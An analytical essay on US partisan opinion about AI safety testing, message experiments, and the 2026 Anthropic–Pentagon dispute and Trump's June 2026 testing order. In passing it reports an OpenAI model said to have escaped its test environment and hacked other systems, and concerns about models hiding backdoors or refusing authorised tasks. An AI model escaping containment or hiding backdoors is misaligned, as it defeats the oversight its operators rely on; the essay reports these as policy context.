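Few polls ask about catastrophe and report the answers by party. One from April 2025 found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The parties differ more about jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI.

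Republican voters want to go further on AI testing than Trump has. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to submit models for security review voluntarily. A week later the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal review before release. The Star-Telegram reported that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported it. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

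Americans for Responsible Innovation polled Republican voters that spring. 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% thought companies should test voluntarily, and 12% would release models without tests, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Both advocacy groups wanted these results and chose the questions, but their findings are close to those of pollsters with less at stake. Few Republicans chose the administration's own policy when it was one of the three options.

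The party gap can disappear when a poll question concerns national security. In June 2024 AIPI asked voters to choose between racing to build extremely powerful AI first and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. According to TIME, 75% of each party chose the careful approach. The question presented caution as protection against foreign adversaries, whereas Cruz had argued that caution would help China. A Fox News poll in December 2025 instead asked voters to choose between caution and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters still chose caution, though Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans, according to Balara (2025).

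### Questions that mention bias

Of these polls, one from the University of Maryland comes closest to asking about bias and catastrophic risk together. It covered 1,202 adults from 30 July to 8 August 2025, a week after Trump's AI Action Plan came out. Respondents were asked whether software that makes decisions in health care, hiring, banking, welfare and criminal justice should have to pass a government test for biased decisions, breaches of regulations and security vulnerabilities. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were in favor.

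Respondents had read briefings and arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation, but larger majorities found the arguments for it convincing. Mentioning bias did not turn Republicans against a test stricter than Colorado's law, which requires no government exam.

The result is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. A security flaw in lending software is very different from a bioweapon, and Republicans could have read "biased decisions" as decisions slanted against conservatives. Trump's order on "woke AI", signed the week before, used the word in that sense.

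In March 2025, Change Research asked voters whether the government should have strict rules to make AI "safe and fair" even if they slow innovation (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). 62% of voters agreed, as did a majority of Republicans. No one asked a similar group about rules to make AI "safe" alone, so we can't know whether adding "fair" reduced support.

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked about harm and bias separately. They surveyed 1,756 Americans in the first week of March 2024, days after Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people. Respondents rated the importance of several features of AI services from 1 to 7. Preventing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" averaged 5.65, and reducing bias to ensure "fairness and equity" across groups averaged 5.54. The difference is tiny, given that answers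 typically varied by more than 1.5 points.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected Republicans to resist work on bias but to be more open to safety measures. In a combined analysis of American and German respondents, supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated both goals higher than other respondents did. The party difference on bias was smaller in the United States than in Germany, even though the American dispute over "woke AI" was much louder.

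The table sets the party figures side by side.

| Subject of the question | Date and sample | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025, 5,023 adults | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | February 2026, 5,119 adults | 61% | 74% | Democrats +13 | Pew Research Center |
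| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | February–March 2026, 1,330 citizens | 53% | 77% | Democrats +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Favour regulating AI | March 2026, national poll | 61% | 56% | Republicans +5 | Axios |
| Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if slower | 2025, national poll of adults | 79% | 88% | Democrats +9 | Vigers and Lall |
| AI will threaten humanity's future | April 2025, national poll | 53% | 60% | Democrats +7 | Cobb County Courier |
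| Formal review of models before release | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 64% | 76% | Democrats +12 | Star-Telegram |
| Careful approach, to keep tools from terrorists and adversaries | June 2024, voters | 75% | 75% | None | TIME |
| Government test for bias, legal breaches and security flaws | July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | 84% | 81% | Republicans +3 | Program for Public Consultation |

Small gaps between the parties in this table may be noise. A poll of about 1,000 people might include 400 supporters of each party, which gives the difference between them a margin of error of roughly seven points. The pollsters also drew their samples differently, so the 20-point difference between Republican support for the Maryland test and for AIPI's review does not show that mentioning bias raises support. The widest gap between the parties is on a question that does not mention bias.

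### Officials before the backlash

Elected officials already differed by party on AI policy before critics began calling it woke. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023, months before Biden's executive order on AI. Officials rated policies from −2 (strongly disagree that the policy would benefit the country) to 2 (strongly agree).

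Hatz and colleagues estimate that Republicans' support for bias audits of hiring software was about 0.77 points below Democrats', after adjusting for age, education and other differences. The gap was 0.73 on whether the government should regulate AI at all, 0.61 on rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", and about 1.7 on a universal basic income. Of the three AI questions, the one that combined safety and fairness had the smallest gap, but the margins of error overlap, so bias audits may not have been any more partisan than AI regulation in general.

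The parties largely agreed about what AI would do, and disagreed more about policy. By 2023, after ChatGPT came out, most local Republican officials supported regulation, but Congress was only beginning to argue about the subject.

### Experiments with warnings

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show how a message affects people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the old complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential danger. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

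Reading about existential danger raised people's belief that AI could cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. That result did not replicate in the third and largest experiment. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

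So catastrophic risk probably does not crowd out AI bias in people's minds, at least after they read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that catastrophic risk could still crowd out bias in funding and on official agendas. Officials can change an agenda without waiting for public opinion to change, as the French did before the Paris summit.

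The experiments do not test the taint explanation either, because no group read about both kinds of harm together. The largest set of message tests on bias has a similar limit. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, showed short messages to 7,867 adults, about 40% of them Republicans, in three surveys in 2022 and 2023. Its materials compared AI to an amplifier of society's prejudices, among other things. According to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), every message was about bias, so the results cannot show how people would respond to a warning about catastrophe, with or without a message about bias.

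*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, trying to use present harms to make them take catastrophe seriously. Participants responded to a script as they heard it. The script began with jobs, data centres, children, privacy and what the firm called dehumanisation, then moved on to catastrophe and regulation. In the first round it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round the firm replaced these with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others in an attack on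 the AI platform Hugging Face.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), that story made catastrophe plausible to people who had called it fearmongering. Conservatives then "grudgingly" accepted regulation, and preferred specific measures to the general idea. Engagious had no control group and also changed other parts of the script, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the script's bridging seemed to work on conservatives, and its list of present harms did not include AI bias. Participants had already supported all six proposed policies in the first round, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

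### How to test the taint explanation

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial listed in an online registry and due to finish on 1 November 2026, comes fairly close to testing the effect of joining AI bias and catastrophic risk. Participants think about one of their identities, such as their economic position, and then give their views on policies in areas that include national security and discrimination. But the trial compares identities and does not combine the two subjects in one policy.

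In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign Republicans to read one of four descriptions of the same bill, then ask them whether their representative should vote for it.

| Group | Description of the bill |
|---|---|
| Testing only | The government must test the most powerful AI models for help with biological weapons and for escape from human control |
| Testing and bias | The same, plus tests for unfair treatment by race or sex |
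| Testing and arithmetic | The same as testing only, plus tests for mistakes in arithmetic |
| Testing with a history | The same as testing only, plus a sentence explaining that the agency used to work on AI bias and has stopped |

Comparing the first two groups would show whether bundling reduces Republican support. The arithmetic group controls for the possibility that people dislike any longer bill. The group told about the agency's past would test whether that past alone lowers support, since its bill contains nothing about bias. If support were lower in that group than in the testing-only group, changing an institute's remit would not be enough to repair its reputation.

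Suppose 64% of Republicans support the testing-only bill, as in AIPI's poll, and researchers want to detect a fall to 59%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.59 × 0.41) ÷ 0.05²

or about 1,480 Republicans. Correcting for three comparisons raises this to about 1,980, or 7,900 in all. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had 4,800 participants of all political views in four groups. If about half were conservatives, each group had some 600 of them, enough to detect a fall of about eight points but not five.

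To test whether mentioning bias reduces support more among Republicans than among Democrats, researchers would need to include Democrats and recruit nearly twice as many people from each party for every group. Even then, the experiment would measure only a first reaction to a paragraph, not the effect of two years of hearing politicians call AI safety woke.

### Voters and their representatives

Even if Republican voters want testing, their representatives have not required it. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's Action Plan, who has since left the White House, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. According to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the administration nevertheless told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. In Florida, an AI "bill of rights" backed by Governor Ron DeSantis failed.

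A poll counts everyone equally and rarely measures how much they care. If 70% of a senator's voters want testing but only one in a hundred would change their vote over it, the senator risks little by voting against it. A donor who cares a great deal can pay for a primary opponent, a president can endorse one, and activists can choose which bills to draw attention to. A backlash could therefore happen entirely among politicians, staff and donors, with the public hardly noticing, and none of the polls in the table would detect it.

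In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) use a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to propose four triggers of party division among legislators: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they prefer, who takes part, and which part of the legislature handles the issue. Joining AI bias to catastrophic risk could set off the first and third triggers, because it changes the definition of the problem and brings in new participants. A mandate could set off the second, the choice of policy tools, even if a bill does not mention bias.

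Voters may also follow their leaders later on. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note, as background to their experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue. Trump's stated opinion can matter a great deal to his supporters. In a POLITICO experiment, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill he endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. If Republicans follow their leaders on AI too, today's polls may show what they think about AI testing before those leaders have asked them to oppose it.

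## The dispute with Anthropic and the return of model testing, 2025–2026

On 27 February 2026 Trump told his followers that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic is known more for its concern with catastrophic risk than for work on fairness, so its case could help show whether critics had extended the "woke" label from fairness to catastrophic risk. Seven weeks later, senior White House officials were discussing Anthropic's newest model with its chief executive. By June Trump had signed an order under which the government would test such models before release.

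### From "fear-mongering" to a deadline

David Sacks began the public quarrel in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andreessen had made much the same charge against people across the industry in 2023. Sacks had some reason to single out Anthropic. According to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise*, the company had opposed the administration's attempts to override state AI laws and had funded political committees fighting those attempts.

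Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier models. In the same month, Sacks accused the company of trying to bring in "woke AI" rules through Democratic states such as California. But SB 53 contains nothing on discrimination, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law seems neither "woke" nor especially burdensome for start-ups.

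Meanwhile the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was satisfied with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the order, the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

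That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the department's AI contracts, instructing officials to write "any lawful use" into them. The instruction appeared in a section of a memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and the section also ruled out models tuned to DEI. A few days later Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that "Department of War AI will not be woke" and that he wanted weapons, not "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge".

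Cruz had attacked the link Biden made between AI bias and catastrophic risk. Hegseth himself linked DEI with a supplier's limits on surveillance, treating both in his memorandum as symptoms of the same idealism, although they have no natural connection.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Republicans had called that law the wrong tool when Biden used it to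 collect test results.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that the "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Hegseth then announced the designation and accused the company of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

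### The Pentagon's case and the company's

The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to the president and the voters, rather than the firm selling a military tool, should decide how to use it within the law. The department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing people from targeting decisions, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026). On that view, Anthropic was demanding a contractual ban on things nobody planned to do and gaining a say in military operations as a result.

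Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits at a December meeting, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one. He said a commander in the middle of an operation could not rely on that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

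Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which contains the government's whole written justification, added the technical worry that an AI model is a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" if a hostile company controlled it. Researchers on catastrophic risk share the worry that nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to be sure what it will do. Michael was using it against Anthropic, the company that talks about it most.

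Anthropic limited Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits "reasonable" and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

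The Pentagon had worked under these limits for two years without calling them a danger. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has it, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. A supplier's limits can still hinder an agency without any ill will. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

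Anthropic's argument about surveillance is in effect an argument for a new law. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy doubted that the designation was legal, but thought that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal limits on war or surveillance.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes. The courts disagreed.

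| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the ban and the designation | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: officials unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech | 25 September: upholds the designation, 2–1 |
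| Effect | Other agencies may use Claude | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contracts |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. She relied on the wording of the two posts, on Michael's complaint that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and on an email he sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. Michael wrote of a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials who believed that a supplier might sabotage their software would be unlikely to be so close to signing a contract with it.

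In Washington, the majority found that Anthropic's motive did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. He and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump nominees, had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute's application depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, nominated by the first President Bush, dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

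On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

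### Whether fairness came into it

Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerns AI bias. Judge Lin described Michael's memorandum and the evidence behind it in detail, but mentioned no complaint about what Claude had told users on race, sex or politics. The "hidden biases" in the memorandum are ones a saboteur might plant. If officials thought Claude was slanted, they could have used Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, but they used laws about sabotage.

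In Defense One, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution nevertheless treats political bias as the core of the administration's case. She had tested for such bias in 2025 by putting more than 80 questions from two political quizzes to several leading models, repeating each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly declined to give an opinion, though the previous version had answered readily. Musk's Grok had shifted towards his own politics. Wirtschafter warns that quizzes are a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation, and newer versions of Claude have since come out. Even so, the Pentagon was bringing Grok into its classified systems without asking for more neutral answers, which would be surprising if officials were mainly concerned about political bias.

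OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company shared Anthropic's limits, and shortly after Hegseth's announcement OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Duffy, the company claimed to have kept three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The third is much closer to the concerns of fairness advocates than anything Anthropic had asked for. Trump did not call OpenAI woke, but the two companies differed in more than their politics, since OpenAI had agreed to the department's terms without a public fight.

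In a leaked memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei said he thought the department disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported regulation and had held to its limits. He was angry and arguing Anthropic's side, but he did not mention fairness either. Earlier that month, a senior defence official had told Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

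By February 2026, "woke" therefore seems to have become a general term of hostility for a company that said no to the administration and shared some of its opponents' views. The right was divided over the designation. Dean Ball, who had drafted Trump's AI plan, called it "attempted corporate murder" in Axios' *Former Trump official*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from two right-leaning or free-market groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Cato Institute, and from the American Civil Liberties Union.

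The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security cannot end a court's review. But he objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", an argument that does not depend on claims of wokeness.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

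On 7 April, with Judge Lin's first ruling in force, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations would use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defend computer systems. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". News outlets reported that the budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the model was now in use at NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had just called Anthropic a risk to national security.

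The White House then worked on an executive order about such models. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The administration rejected the draft, and on 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

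Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to draw up a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model next. Trump ruled out requiring a licence or approval to release a model.

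| | Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Trump's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Those above a published amount of computing | Those the NSA director designates after classified tests |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattack |
| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security, with Commerce consulted |
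| Bias | In the definition of red-teaming, but not in the required tests | Absent |

This was the first time Trump had asked for early access in an order of his own, but CAISI already had agreements with laboratories. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. TechTarget, a technology publisher, doubts that the scheme will be voluntary in practice for firms that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. The treatment of Anthropic in February can only have strengthened that doubt.

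For most of the year after it dropped bias, the administration added little to its testing programme. It acted once a model could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that frightened banks and security officials. This timing suggests that it was responding to what Lutnick called "demonstrable risks" more than to any change in political coalitions. Biological weapons had been separated from fairness just as thoroughly, yet Trump's June order does not mention them.

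### CAISI loses its voice

CAISI gained little from the new interest in testing. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation results. It had published a good deal until then, including a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May.

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Budd, 2026). He supported the order and the NSA's part in it, but he thought that public findings helped researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports on "significant security vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's models let American firms avoid them. He asked that CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible.

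Two years earlier Cruz had attacked the same institute as radical. Budd, also a Republican senator, was now defending its research, which is some evidence that the damage to its reputation among Republicans was not permanent. But he presented CAISI as part of the competition with China and did not mention its past work, so his letter also fits the advice Ball and others gave after the 2024 election to drop everything except national security.

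The White House finished its testing framework on 3 August, weeks after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). In September it had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers what to try. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good or whether officials have treated companies equally.

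### The accord and the autumn

In February, Hegseth wrote that his decision on Anthropic was final and that the company's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the designation, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Forbes and NDTV Profit describe the accord as voluntary and without legal force, and say it calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

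By November Commerce had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The center had no permanent head. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor had resigned after a few months. The center's allocation was still $10 million a year.

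Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House now wanted the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will shape the centre's findings on cybersecurity and bioweapons. Others think that being closer to Trump might bring it attention and money. The White House said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

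Officials and senators had by this time almost stopped using the vocabulary of 2023.

| Document | Words for the danger | Bias or fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Michael's memorandum, 2 March | "manipulation", "drift", "hidden biases or backdoors" | Only as a hidden fault in a model |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | "advanced cyber capabilities", "new national security considerations" | Absent |
| Budd's letter, 26 June | "security vulnerabilities", "data poisoning" | Absent |
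| White House accord, 29 September | "Super Intelligence", in the title | Not among the reported commitments |

The June order does not use the words "catastrophic" or "safety". The Congressional Research Service interprets it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity. Trump did write of "responsible AI adoption", although NIST had removed "responsible AI" from its agreement with partners in March 2025. At least one of the suspect phrases had therefore become acceptable again.

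### How much one company can show

Anthropic is an unusual company, and several things about it could have provoked the administration. It lobbied against Trump's policy on state laws, it had ties to effective altruism, its chief executive had not backed Trump, and it publicly refused a Pentagon demand during preparations for a war. One case is not enough to show how much each of these contributed. The case is also an imperfect test of attitudes to catastrophic risk, because the quarrel was over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and surveillance is a civil liberties issue that worries many conservatives too.

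The case counts against the simple form of the taint explanation. The contract did not cover fairness, and no one in the dispute asked Anthropic to give it up. Hegseth would have wanted the two limits removed even if the company had never published anything about bias, and the word "woke" followed from its refusal to remove them.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. After three years of complaints about "woke AI", Trump's and Hegseth's supporters already disliked the word "woke" and connected it with AI companies, so the two men could use it to describe a dispute over contract terms as a fight with the left. Without those years of complaints, they would probably have found another insult, and Hegseth used several. The word may also have made it harder for Republicans in Congress to defend the company, but senators from both parties had asked the two sides to keep negotiating.

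Of the four explanations, hostility to particular people gains the most support from this dispute. Officials shut out one company while a competitor with similar stated limits took its place, as one would expect if that explanation were right. But hostility varied within the government. The Pentagon fought Anthropic in two courts while the White House discussed Mythos with the company, and Trump later accepted its signature on his accord. Catastrophic-risk work got further in those months than at any time since Trump revoked Biden's order, though it covered only cyberattacks, was voluntary and took place mostly in secret.
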